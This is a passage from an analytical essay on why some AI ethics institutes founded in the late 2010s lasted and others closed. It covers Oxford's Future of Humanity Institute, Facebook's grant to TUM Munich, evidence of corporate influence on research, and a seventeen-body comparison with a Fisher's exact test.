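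The institute also gives people from different disciplines a common employer. The six people it recruited in 2025 included specialists in cognitive science, infectious disease and digital product design. A philosophy or computer science department might have struggled to justify some of those appointments, a problem FHI had at Oxford.

CFI gave up some independence in return. The institute's manager reports to an official of the School and has to contribute to the School's wider priorities. Cambridge has so far added staff, but if it needed to save money, it could now merge the three centres more easily than when they were separate.

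The subjects covered by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) have changed less than its finances. Its 2015 plan centred on the long-term safety of AI but also covered nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons. CFI's current *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* still combines the two. It lists fairness, colonialism and inequality alongside catastrophic risk, the testing of advanced models and whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Contacts made on the course helped one graduate find a job at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute.

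### An institute with money it could not spend

FHI was older than the AI ethics institutes founded between 2016 and 2019 and had a wider subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, with a three-year grant from the computing entrepreneur James Martin, to study large questions about humanity's future. AI became a major subject there around 2011, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of machines much cleverer than people. Bostrom also led Oxford's part of CFI.

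The Future of Humanity Institute was short of money for its first decade. Sandberg, one of its first researchers, reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that 60 per cent of its income up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had funded. Another 20 per cent came from the insurance company Amlin and the rest from private donors. Researchers sometimes had to take on less relevant work to bring in money. The Amlin project examined whether insurers' shared computer models could cause them all to fail together. It was interesting but "not a natural fit".

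The American funder Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, and a third bigger than the grant that founded CFI. FHI grew to about 40 staff and set up new teams on biological risks and AI governance.

Much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent. To use it, FHI needed the faculty to advertise jobs, approve candidates and issue contracts. According to Sandberg, the faculty had too few administrators for this, and then imposed a series of hiring freezes. An endowment would not have helped, because the faculty could have blocked spending from that too.

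FHI and the faculty were poorly matched from the beginning. FHI wanted to recruit quickly, from any discipline, on contracts of two or three years. About 30 per cent of its hires had their contracts renewed. The faculty mainly appointed philosophers, often for a whole career. Sandberg writes that senior researchers from other disciplines were almost impossible to hire, and that the insistence on conventional academic careers sometimes prevented FHI from recruiting people from under-represented groups.

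FHI's staff invented a unit of administrative effort, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

### Why Oxford closed it

A freeze on hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute began in 2020. According to the statement that replaced the institute's website, the Faculty of Philosophy imposed the freeze and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

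Bostrom called FHI's closure "death by bureaucracy" in a statement to The Guardian, quoted in Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. FHI's leaders believed the restrictions were meant to weaken the institute. They pointed to work it had been forced to abandon, such as an expansion of its COVID-19 case forecasts. A donor had offered to fund the expansion, but it would have needed outside software engineers, and getting the university to accept the money proved too difficult.

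The university has given much less detail. It called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers in a statement that *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces from the philosophy blog Daily Nous. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough writes that he sent the university detailed questions and received another short statement. In it, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on closure after doing so. Both times, it said that others at Oxford were likely to continue working in the field.

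Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted this. The explanation is believable because FHI had become larger than the faculty meant to administer it. But the faculty had contributed to the problem by keeping the institute short of staff. FHI's senior operations manager sometimes worked 22-hour days, and when she left in June 2022, the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator.

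FHI also appears to have been difficult to host. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before he went to Cambridge, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email system and travelled without completing risk assessments. Once they bought a visitor a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill.

None of these things would justify closing an institute, but they used up goodwill that FHI needed. The institute then annoyed the university further by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford.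 Sandberg, who defends the institute on most points, admits that it "did not invest enough in university politics".

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The faculty's decision on contracts came a few months later, but the university told Bostrom that the decision was unconnected to the email. Nor can the email explain the freeze, which had begun more than two years before the email became public.

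The most likely cause of the restrictions is a long conflict over rules, made worse by bad management on both sides. The pandemic may explain how the freeze started, because many universities restricted hiring in 2020, but it doesn't explain well why the restrictions lasted more than three years, and it explains the ban on raising money even less well. The evidence for conflict and bad management comes largely from former FHI staff, because the faculty has never published its own account. Several staff said relations got worse after a new faculty chair took office in 2018, and that chair declined to speak to Ough.

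FHI's leaders discussed appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom later said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

### The team that left in time

FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, had already left the university in 2021. Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to establish the programme, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI. Sandberg reports that it left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At about the same time, the AI Now Institute was preparing to leave New York University.

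GovAI's history helps in judging what happened to FHI, because the two had shared a faculty, a building and many colleagues. Both also received funding from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has been one of GovAI's main supporters. Leaving Oxford made GovAI independent of the university, but it still relied on one large donor.

GovAI had advantages over FHI besides its independence. Its subject was easier to explain to governments than the distant future of humanity, and interest in it grew rapidly after the release of ChatGPT. It also left Oxford while its team was still intact. By 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size, so even if the rest of the institute had followed GovAI out then, there would have been much less to save.

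GovAI studies how to regulate the most advanced AI systems and how to enforce the rules by controlling computing power. It also runs fellowships for people entering the field. Jonas Schuett was working there when he and two colleagues wrote their guide to designing ethics boards. Ben Garfinkel, one of the original team at FHI, took over as director after Dafoe moved to DeepMind. Another early member, Jade Leung, is now at Britain's AI Security Institute.

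Oxford still helped GovAI succeed by lending its name to an unknown research programme, and FHI gave the programme colleagues and several years to develop. A group of young researchers who started outside any institution in 2017 might have found it harder to get officials to listen. Leaving the university became practical once GovAI had its own reputation and funder.

The rest of FHI's staff dispersed, and its functions are now divided among many organisations. Toby Ord, another senior researcher, went to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, so some of the research did continue at Oxford, as the university had said it would. Anders Sandberg joined a new centre for long-term futures. Others had gone to AI companies, government bodies and charities.

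### Large gifts at Oxford and Stanford

While Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy was restricting FHI, it was also setting up its new Institute for Ethics in AI, which began appointing its first academics in 2020. The faculty therefore had no general objection to studying AI. The new institute's work was much closer to what a philosophy department already did, and the university had promised to create the institute when it accepted Stephen Schwarzman's £150 million.

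The gift was mainly for the humanities centre's building, which gives the institute space but no money for salaries. If Oxford had invested all of the gift and paid out 4 per cent a year, it would have produced £6 million a year, as much as Cambridge's three centres now spend together.

Some of the Oxford institute's staff hold academic posts in the faculty and could go on teaching philosophy if the institute closed. They include its first director, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas, and associate professors such as Carissa Véliz, who writes about privacy. Associate professors at Oxford usually also belong to a college, which gives them a second employer. The institute's early-career fellows have fixed-term contracts and would be much more likely to lose their jobs.

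The faculty posts also influence what the institute studies. Its academics have written about human rights, democracy and what makes a life go well. These are established subjects in philosophy, so they have less need than FHI's researchers did to persuade colleagues that their work belongs in the faculty. FHI took up the risks of advanced AI before any department recognised the subject. An institute with faculty posts is probably safer, but it may be slower to take up a new subject in this way.

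Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) started in 2019 with more ambitious plans, reportedly aiming to raise more than $1 billion. An endowment of that size would provide at least $40 million a year at a 4 per cent payout, but universities usually count many kinds of gift towards such targets, including money for professorships, buildings and single projects.

Some of Stanford's endowment supports professorships rather than HAI directly. Fei-Fei Li, a founding co-director of the institute, holds a computer science professorship named after the venture capital firm Sequoia. Her co-director, the philosopher John Etchemendy, held a named chair in the School of Humanities and Sciences. Posts like these belong to the university's departments and schools, so they would remain if the institute closed.

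HAI's research grants are more temporary. The largest scheme, which Reid Hoffman and his wife Michelle Yee fund, began in 2020. It gives a team up to $500,000 for the first year and offers the most promising teams up to $2 million more over the next two. The professors who win these grants keep their jobs when the money ends, but the postdoctoral researchers they hired may not. Because the grants are temporary, HAI can quickly switch to different projects as the field changes, but its agenda is also more sensitive to what donors want to support.

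HAI's purpose was always broader than ethics. The institute develops AI, studies its effects and teaches policymakers about it. Its best-known publication, the yearly AI Index, collects figures on research, investment, laws and public opinion, and is widely used by governments and journalists. HAI could therefore move far from the ethical questions of 2019 without abandoning its stated mission.

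## Whether company money changed the institutes' work

Donors to Stanford's HAI can influence it by choosing which projects to fund. Critics of the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) feared more direct influence, because Facebook gave the institute its founding gift of $7.5 million over five years. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, announced the gift in January 2019, less than a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

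### Facebook's gift to Munich

The institute's founding director, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, said a written agreement left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, according to Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). Facebook said it would not require the institute to report which studies it chose or published. No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board.

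The money was to pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, not permanent professors. Lütge argued that this would reduce the pressure to win a second grant, and so the temptation to avoid annoying Facebook. His argument makes sense for the university, which would have no salaries to keep paying, but is less convincing for the institute, which would shrink when the money for its temporary staff ran out. Facebook (2019) had also called the grant an initial one, so the institute could hope for more.

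Williams (2019) noted in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new* that Facebook planned to offer "an industry perspective on academic research proposals". The university replied that researchers could ignore that perspective. Julia Powles, a technology law scholar in Australia, objected that some of the hardest ethical questions about AI concerned Facebook itself. *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, an article on the German digital rights site Netzpolitik, called the gift successful marketing. Lütge did not really dispute the marketing value, but he thought it acceptable for Facebook to improve its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer.

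Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government how the university would protect the institute's independence. The science ministry's answer, in Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019), ruled out any influence by Facebook. In July Osgyan asked about the contract itself. The ministry gave the same assurance but admitted that it did not have the text and was relying on the university's word, according to Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). The federal government told the Left party that it had no information about the agreement and that protecting academic freedom was the university's job, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019).

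When the institute opened that October, the university described the gift as "not subject to any conditions or expectations" (IEAI's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence officially opened*). But Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen, reported in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that the contract required the university to get Facebook's written approval before replacing Lütge as director. The clause gave Facebook no say over individual projects, and there is no sign that the company ever used it. It was still an important condition, because a director has a say in every appointment and research plan.

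The five years ended in about 2024, and the institute was still running in 2026. It says its money comes from companies, research funding agencies, the university and the Bavarian government. IEAI lists Meta (formerly Facebook) among its "past and current supporters", along with IBM, Fujitsu and the insurer Munich Re. The list does not separate past supporters from current ones, so it is unclear whether Meta gave a second grant. The European Union has also put more than €3.5 million into a doctoral network that the institute leads, which IEAI shares with four partners.

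Facebook's influence is hard to find in the choice of research. The first projects ranged from self-driving cars to regulation, and an engineering university in a car-making city would probably have studied self-driving cars whoever was paying. A later round of seven projects, worth €1.3 million over three years, covered education, law, mining, transport and AI's effect on behaviour, according to IEAI. None of those headings mentions social media or targeted advertising, which are Facebook's business, though the work on behaviour may have touched on them.

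### The charge of capture

The Munich gift came during a wider argument about ethics washing. In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner argued that companies and governments were turning to ethics as an easier alternative to law. They could also choose whichever of the many sets of principles suited them. Wagner wanted ethics bodies to meet minimum standards, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement that ethics does not replace legal rights.

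The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where he helped draft "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons. In Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019, he wrote that industry representatives had pressed for the phrase to be removed, and that the published guidelines contained no red lines. Unlike most critics, Metzinger had seen a text change, but it was a set of guidelines that companies had helped negotiate, not research that a company had paid for.

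Meredith Whittaker argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that modern AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies control. Even academics who take no grants from those companies therefore depend on them to work at the front of the field. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) measured how heavily research on language processing relies on companies' models and data, and similarly argues that researchers with less money cannot work on some problems unless they collaborate with industry. AI Now's refusal of corporate donations would not remove this dependence, but that dependence matters less to an institute that mostly studies law and policy than to one that tests models.

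### Ochigame and the Media Lab

Rodrigo Ochigame's account in The Intercept is the most detailed accusation against any of the institutes founded in these years. He distinguished three policies towards a technology: no legal rules, mild rules that require technical adjustments, and rules that restrict or ban it. He argued that companies could accept the first two, and that talk of "ethical AI" helped them avoid the third. Face recognition was one of his examples. Several American cities had banned its use, while Microsoft was lobbying for laws that would require tests for bias instead.

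Ochigame's main evidence concerned a California bill, S.B. 10, which would end cash bail and expand the use of software to assess defendants before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI asked its academic members, including the Media Lab, to contribute to a statement on the bill. Ochigame and three colleagues at the lab objected to the draft. They said it treated bias as a technical fault that better data could correct, while their own research had led them to oppose the software altogether. Arrest records reflect where police have looked for crime, so a model trained on them will repeat that pattern.

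The Partnership's final version added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession that was easy to make because none of the large companies in the Partnership sold such software. He and his colleagues urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to leave the Partnership. The lab stayed, although Ito seems to have agreed with much of the criticism. He told the hedge fund manager David Siegel that "they water down stuff we try to say", and in private he compared the promotion of AI ethics to whitewashing.

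Ito did not respond to The Intercept, and neither did Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, who had taken part in one of these conversations. The closest thing to the lab's account is therefore its published work. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017), which Ito wrote with four others, warned that people might wrongly see risk assessment as a neutral way to make criminal justice fairer. An article on the MIT Media Lab's website said that machine predictions about vulnerable people could hurt those already disadvantaged. The lab and its Harvard partner had also urged Massachusetts legislators to be cautious.

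The lab's researchers do not seem to have softened their findings. Ochigame's charge is better supported as a complaint that the lab kept lending its name to the Partnership, a coalition whose statements the lab's director thought too weak. The Partnership's position later shifted, and it came out against such software.

### Counting the ties

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how far large technology companies had spread into academic AI. They compared 14 of these companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council had spent more than $130 million and paid for nearly 2,600 papers by 1986. Much of this was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with smoking and health. The lawyers who controlled the money turned down proposals that assumed nicotine was addictive, so the council could influence research without needing anyone to falsify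 results.

Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but no comparable evidence exists for technology companies. The Abdallas say they cannot show intent, and instead counted the companies' links to conferences and faculty. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent tie to one of the companies. The exception was a workshop on finance, whose organisers included heads of AI at large banks. FAccT, the conference that grew out of the fairness workshops, took money from Google in each of its first three years and from Microsoft and Facebook in two. Among computer science faculty at four leading universities, more than half of those whose funding the Abdallas could trace had received money from these companies.

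At FAccT in 2022, Meg Young, Michael Katell and Peaks Krafft argued that the conference should learn from medicine, where researchers have long worried about companies that pay for studies of their own products. Some of the people surveyed for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) wanted stricter disclosure of funding and fewer company researchers among the organisers. Others hoped to keep industry involved because it employed many good researchers. These are opinions about companies' influence, and *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that there is still little research on how sponsorship affects conferences in any discipline.

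The best recent measurement comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff within each journal's disclosure period, which was three to five years.

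| Group | Share with a company tie |
|---|---|
| Articles with at least one tied author | 49% |
| Articles that revealed a tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Articles that declared no competing interests but had a tie | 42% |
| Individual authors | 21% |
| Academic editors | 34% |
| Peer reviewers who gave their names | 30% |

Half the articles had company ties, but only a fifth of the authors did, because the ties belonged mostly to prominent people who published often. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration. After allowing for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that people with company ties were involved in writing or reviewing about 80 per cent of the articles.

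That estimate defines ties broadly. A professor who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as tied, even if the new article is about a competitor and no money changed hands. But the figures are probably too low in another respect. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

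### How money could change the work

These figures measure exposure to company money, not its effect on what researchers wrote. A direct test would compare funded and unfunded studies of the same question. Medical researchers have done this for drugs and tobacco, and found that studies with industry links tend to favour the industry. None of the studies above does this for AI ethics. It would be difficult because much of the field consists of arguments and proposals, with no agreed result to compare them with.

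The evidence of company influence is strongest for the choice of topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the articles they studied into five groups by the earlier work they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would be expected if companies preferred research that put responsibility on users, but it could also have arisen if scholars of misinformation found it easier to get companies' cooperation. The researchers do not claim to have proved the cause.

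Cynthia Dwork, who led an influential 2012 paper on algorithmic fairness, told Ochigame that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and that her managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because the company was building an advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. Microsoft declined to comment. If her account is right, a commercial motive helped start a line of research that other people later used to criticise companies.

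Money can also affect who does the work. A company can shift a whole field by supporting researchers whose interests already suit it, without asking anyone to change what they write. The concentration of ties among a few social media researchers fits this explanation, but the reason may be more innocent, that companies want to work with the best-known people. The clause about Munich's director is firmer evidence that a funder wanted some control over personnel, though only at one institute.

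Direct vetoes are well documented inside companies, the best-known being Google's order to Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper. The clearest example outside companies is from 2017, when New America, a Washington think tank that took money from Google, parted with a team of researchers after the team's leader praised a European fine against Google. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, had reportedly complained. New America denied that Google was behind the decision. No comparable case has come to light at the Munich institute or the Media Lab.

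Self-censorship is the hardest kind of influence to detect because it leaves no record. Williams writes that academics sometimes tell journalists they would rather not comment on a company that funds them, but does not say how often. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) argues that companies' power over careers has a chilling effect, and that universities add to it when they count industry grants as a sign of good performance. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement of the effect.

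### What funded researchers say in reply

Researchers who take company money usually point first to their contracts. A guarantee of free publication, like the one Lütge described, is useful, and Google's ethics staff had nothing like it when they wanted to use Waymo's data. But such a guarantee doesn't help if researchers never propose a project because it might upset the donor, and outsiders can't check the guarantee if the contract is secret.

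They can also point to critical work that funders did not stop. The Media Lab's papers against risk assessment came from a centre with many corporate ties. AI Now criticised the industry while it still had company supporters. The Intercept published Ochigame's attack on a fund that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar had helped to pay for, although Omidyar also funded The Intercept. These cases show that technology money does not always prevent criticism. They are weaker evidence about the typical grant, because a few famous critics can coexist with many quiet colleagues, and a company may find it useful to be seen paying for criticism.

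The strongest reply is that companies have access and knowledge that researchers need. Only a platform can run an experiment across its whole network, and only its staff know exactly how the system works. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that research with company involvement often provides new insights for this reason. Other academics, journalists and policymakers also give it about twice as much attention as independent work. A rule that kept academics away from companies altogether, which the Abdallas favour for the most serious conflicts, would leave some important questions to the companies' own staff.

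Companies decide who gets access, and may decide what happens to the results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests requiring companies to submit their studies to ethical review, and perhaps to register them before they start. Registration would at least let outsiders count the studies that were never published.

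## What separated the institutes that lasted

It is fairly easy to establish which institutes still exist, but hard to prove that a funder changed an institute's findings. Most institutes with a long public record are famous, and may have had a better chance of lasting from the start. Including four smaller bodies makes the comparison a little fairer.

### Four smaller bodies

The Carnegie Council, a New York non-profit that works on ethics in international affairs, ran its AI and equality programme from 2019 to 2024. In November 2021 the programme published "Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?", which argued that few of the many new initiatives had made any real difference. The Council's *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative* gives no reason for the programme's end, and lists its fellows and all 46 of its advisers as former members. The Council still publishes on emerging technology,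 so some of the work continues without the programme's name or team.

The Institute for Ethical AI in Education, at the University of Buckingham in England, closed because its work was done. It started in October 2018 to write an ethical framework for schools and colleges that buy and use AI, and University of Buckingham's *The Institute for Ethical AI in Education* reports that this took two and a half years. Its funders included Microsoft and the educational publishers Pearson and McGraw Hill, which sell products to the framework's intended readers, but there is no sign that they influenced the text. The bigger problem was that the institute closed about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out and left nobody in charge of updating the framework.

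Australia's 3A Institute lost its name when it became a full university school. The Australian National University (ANU) founded it in 2017 with Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO. The three As were autonomy, agency and assurance, meaning how far a machine should act alone, what it may decide, and how people can know it is safe. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *About 3A Institute*, the institute became a school in 2021, and the school still houses the master's degree that the institute developed. Its founder, Genevieve Bell, directed the school until 2023 and became ANU's vice-chancellor the next year, according to the university. By contrast, the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* reported in April 2026 that CSIRO would merge Data61 with manufacturing research.

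The Center for Applied Data Ethics began in August 2019 with $750,000 from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, enough for one year, according to the University of San Francisco (2019). The university announced another $500,000 for a second year in *Craig Newmark Philanthropies Renews Support for Center for Applied Data Ethics* (2020). The centre is now called the Center for AI & Data Ethics and has a different director. Its *Who We Are* page still lists bias, privacy and regulation among its subjects. An older version of the Center for AI & Data Ethics page lists no visiting fellows after 2023, so that programme may have ended.

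### Seventeen outcomes

The table compares these four with thirteen better-known bodies. "Partly" under function means a successor does some of the work, and under staff it means some of the founding group remain. Universities count as free to publish because academics there do not normally need approval. A dash means that the detail does not seem to be public or that nobody set a term.

| Body | Host or board with power to close it | First main funder | Length of first funding | Free to publish criticism | Name | Function | Staff |
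|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University of Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust | 10 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | University of Oxford | Stephen Schwarzman | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Institute for Human-Centered AI | Stanford University | Private donors | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Technical University of Munich | Facebook | 5 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
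| AI Now Institute | New York University, now its own board | Foundations and companies | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Partnership on AI | Its own board | Technology companies | Several years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Nuffield Foundation | Nuffield Foundation | 5 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Office of Responsible AI | Microsoft | Microsoft | – | Limited | Yes | Yes | Partly |
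| 3A Institute | Australian National University | – | – | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Center for Applied Data Ethics | University of San Francisco | Craig Newmark Philanthropies | 1 year | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | UK government | UK government | – | Limited | No | Partly | No |
| AI & Equality Initiative | Carnegie Council | – | – | Yes | No | Partly | No |
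| DeepMind Ethics & Society | DeepMind | DeepMind | – | Limited | No | Partly | No |
| AI ethics board | Axon | Axon | – | Yes, except secrets | No | Partly | No |
| Outside advisory council | Google | Google | – | Limited | No | No | No |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | Miami Foundation, for the donors | Five donors | About 5 years | Yes | No | No | No |
| Institute for Ethical AI in Education | University of Buckingham | Mostly companies | 2.5 years | Yes | No | No | No |

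Eight of the seventeen institutes still have their original names. Ten still do roughly the work they were founded to do, and successors do part of the work of another four. None of the seventeen is known to have kept its founding staff together.

None of them seems to have ended because money ran out unexpectedly. The Buckingham institute and the Harvard and MIT fund were meant to be temporary. Google cancelled its council, most of Axon's board resigned, and other hosts renamed, promoted or divided what they had created. But the table may be missing institutes that quietly ran out of money.

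A long first grant probably helped. The institutes at Cambridge, Munich and the Nuffield Foundation each began with a promise of at least five years' support from one funder, and all three have kept their names and functions. Their leaders had time to find other money before the first grant ended. But funders may make such promises only to institutes that already look likely to succeed.

The right to publish criticism mattered less to survival. Axon's board published its advice and still collapsed, while Microsoft's office has lasted with no known right to criticise the company in public.

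### Funders, legal status and usefulness

The table offers little evidence that having several funders protected institutes by making the loss of one survivable. Three of the five bodies that started with several funders still have their names, compared with five of the ten known to have started with one. Ada is the clearest counterexample, having lasted with one main supporter throughout.

Funding from several sources may be a result of survival as well as a cause. The Cambridge centre relied mainly on one trust for its first decade and only later developed a mix of fees, university salaries and grants, so its current accounts don't show how it survived its early years.

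A university official or a minister cannot close an institute that has its own legal status. Both bodies in the table with that status, AI Now and the Partnership, have survived, but the other six survivors do not have it. The Cambridge centre is the clearest counterexample, having operated since 2016 without ever being a separate legal body. AI Now is also weak evidence that legal status helps an institute last, because it became a charity only in 2025.

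Legal independence may still protect an institute whose host turns against it. The Governance of AI Program left Oxford and continued as an independent organisation, while the Future of Humanity Institute remained part of the university and closed. Counting which institutes survived can miss this benefit, because independence appears to make no difference for an institute that never needed the protection.

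It is harder to test whether institutes lasted because they were useful to people in power, since knowing that an institute survived makes it easy to conclude that it was useful. Britain's data ethics centre is the best counterexample. Ministers had it work on their own policy in 2021, but it was gone by early 2025. Its form for recording government algorithms spread across government departments, so being useful seems to have helped the centre's work last more than it helped the centre itself.

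AI Now also fits this explanation poorly if "power" means technology companies, which it constantly criticises. But it has been useful to other powerful people, including federal regulators and a mayor of New York.

### Company hosts and Fisher's exact test

A host with a stake in AI products has a reason to close an ethics body that slows them down. In the table, one of the four company-hosted bodies has kept its name, compared with seven of the other thirteen.

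| | Name survives | Name gone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company host | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Other host or none | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 17 |

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is the exception, and therefore fits this pattern least well. Its place in the legal department may have protected it. Having a host without such a stake didn't guarantee survival either, since all four of the smaller bodies lost their names even though none had a company as host.

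Chance can easily produce a gap like the one between 25 per cent and 54 per cent when groups are small. Fisher's exact test measures how easily, on the assumption that the type of host made no difference. Under that assumption, the four company bodies could have been any four of the seventeen, and there are 2,380 ways to choose them.

The next step is to count the choices that would have looked at least as bad for companies, meaning those with one survivor or none:

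- All four come from the nine bodies that lost their names, which can happen in 126 ways.
- One comes from the eight survivors and three from the nine others, which can happen in 8 × 84 = 672 ways.

Together that makes 798 choices out of 2,380, or 34 per cent. If hosts made no difference, a result this bad for companies would turn up about one time in three. The usual two-sided test also counts results at the other extreme that are no more likely than the observed one, which adds 574 choices and raises the figure to 58 per cent. Many researchers want a figure below 5 per cent before they take a difference seriously.

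The result depends heavily on which cases are included. Without the four smaller bodies, the one-sided figure falls from 34 to 12 per cent. Adding two company teams that lost their names, Google's Ethical AI and Microsoft's Ethics and Society, as well lowers it to 3.5 per cent. A writer who wanted a striking result could get one by leaving out some obscure universities and including more of the corporate teams that reporters wrote about. Nobody can draw a random sample, because no complete list of the institutes founded in these years exists.

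The test also treats every outcome as independent, but Google hosted two of the four company bodies, and the same executives may have influenced both. Another problem is that the company group includes two boards of part-time outsiders, which are easier to dissolve than an institute with students and staff, whoever the host is.

The table thus provides little evidence that company hosting was harmful, though it doesn't rule this out. The individual histories are better evidence because they record who closed each body, what the dispute was about and what the company wanted to sell at the time.

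### Two theories of dependence

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organisation needs things that others control, such as money, staff or permission to operate, and whoever controls them gains power over it. This power is greatest when the resource is essential, its owner can freely decide who gets it, and nobody else can supply it.

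On this theory, an institute with a single essential supplier should adjust to that supplier's wishes. The British data ethics centre, which got its money, staff and legal existence from ministers, took on the new job they gave it. Axon's board depended much less on its company. Its members had careers elsewhere, so they were freer to vote against the Taser drone and then resign. Google's ethics researchers relied on Google for their salaries, their data and permission to publish.

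An institute's essential resource can be something other than money. The Future of Humanity Institute needed permission to hire, and the Partnership on AI needs companies to participate.

Ada is again the difficult case because it depends on Nuffield for both money and legal existence, yet shows no sign of having yielded to its funder's wishes. Nuffield may have been satisfied with Ada's work. In its accounts for that year, the Nuffield Foundation (2024) praised Ada's "successful contribution to the EU AI Act". The theory predicts how much power a funder has, but a funder that is satisfied with the work has no need to use that power.

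Philip Selznick used the word co-optation for an organisation's practice of absorbing outsiders into its leadership to head off a threat. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines how this affected the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming. To win local support, the agency gave agricultural colleges and their allies a large part in its farm programme. They helped protect the agency politically, but they also steered the programme towards the interests of established farmers.

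He distinguished formal co-optation, which gives outsiders a visible role but little control, from informal co-optation, which gives real influence, usually unannounced, to outsiders strong enough to do damage.

A company under attack is therefore likely to offer its critics board seats but keep the decisions for itself, as both Google and Axon did. A co-opted board is also likely to be in most danger when it tries to use the influence its title implies, which is roughly what happened over Axon's drone.

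In Selznick's theory, absorbing outsiders changes the organisation too, so the outsiders can still achieve something. Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for six years after its board advised against it. At the Partnership on AI, the companies were the outsiders with real power, since they could leave and take their money. The Partnership did not say whether anyone should use face recognition, which is what one would expect from informal co-optation, though its leaders gave a different reason.

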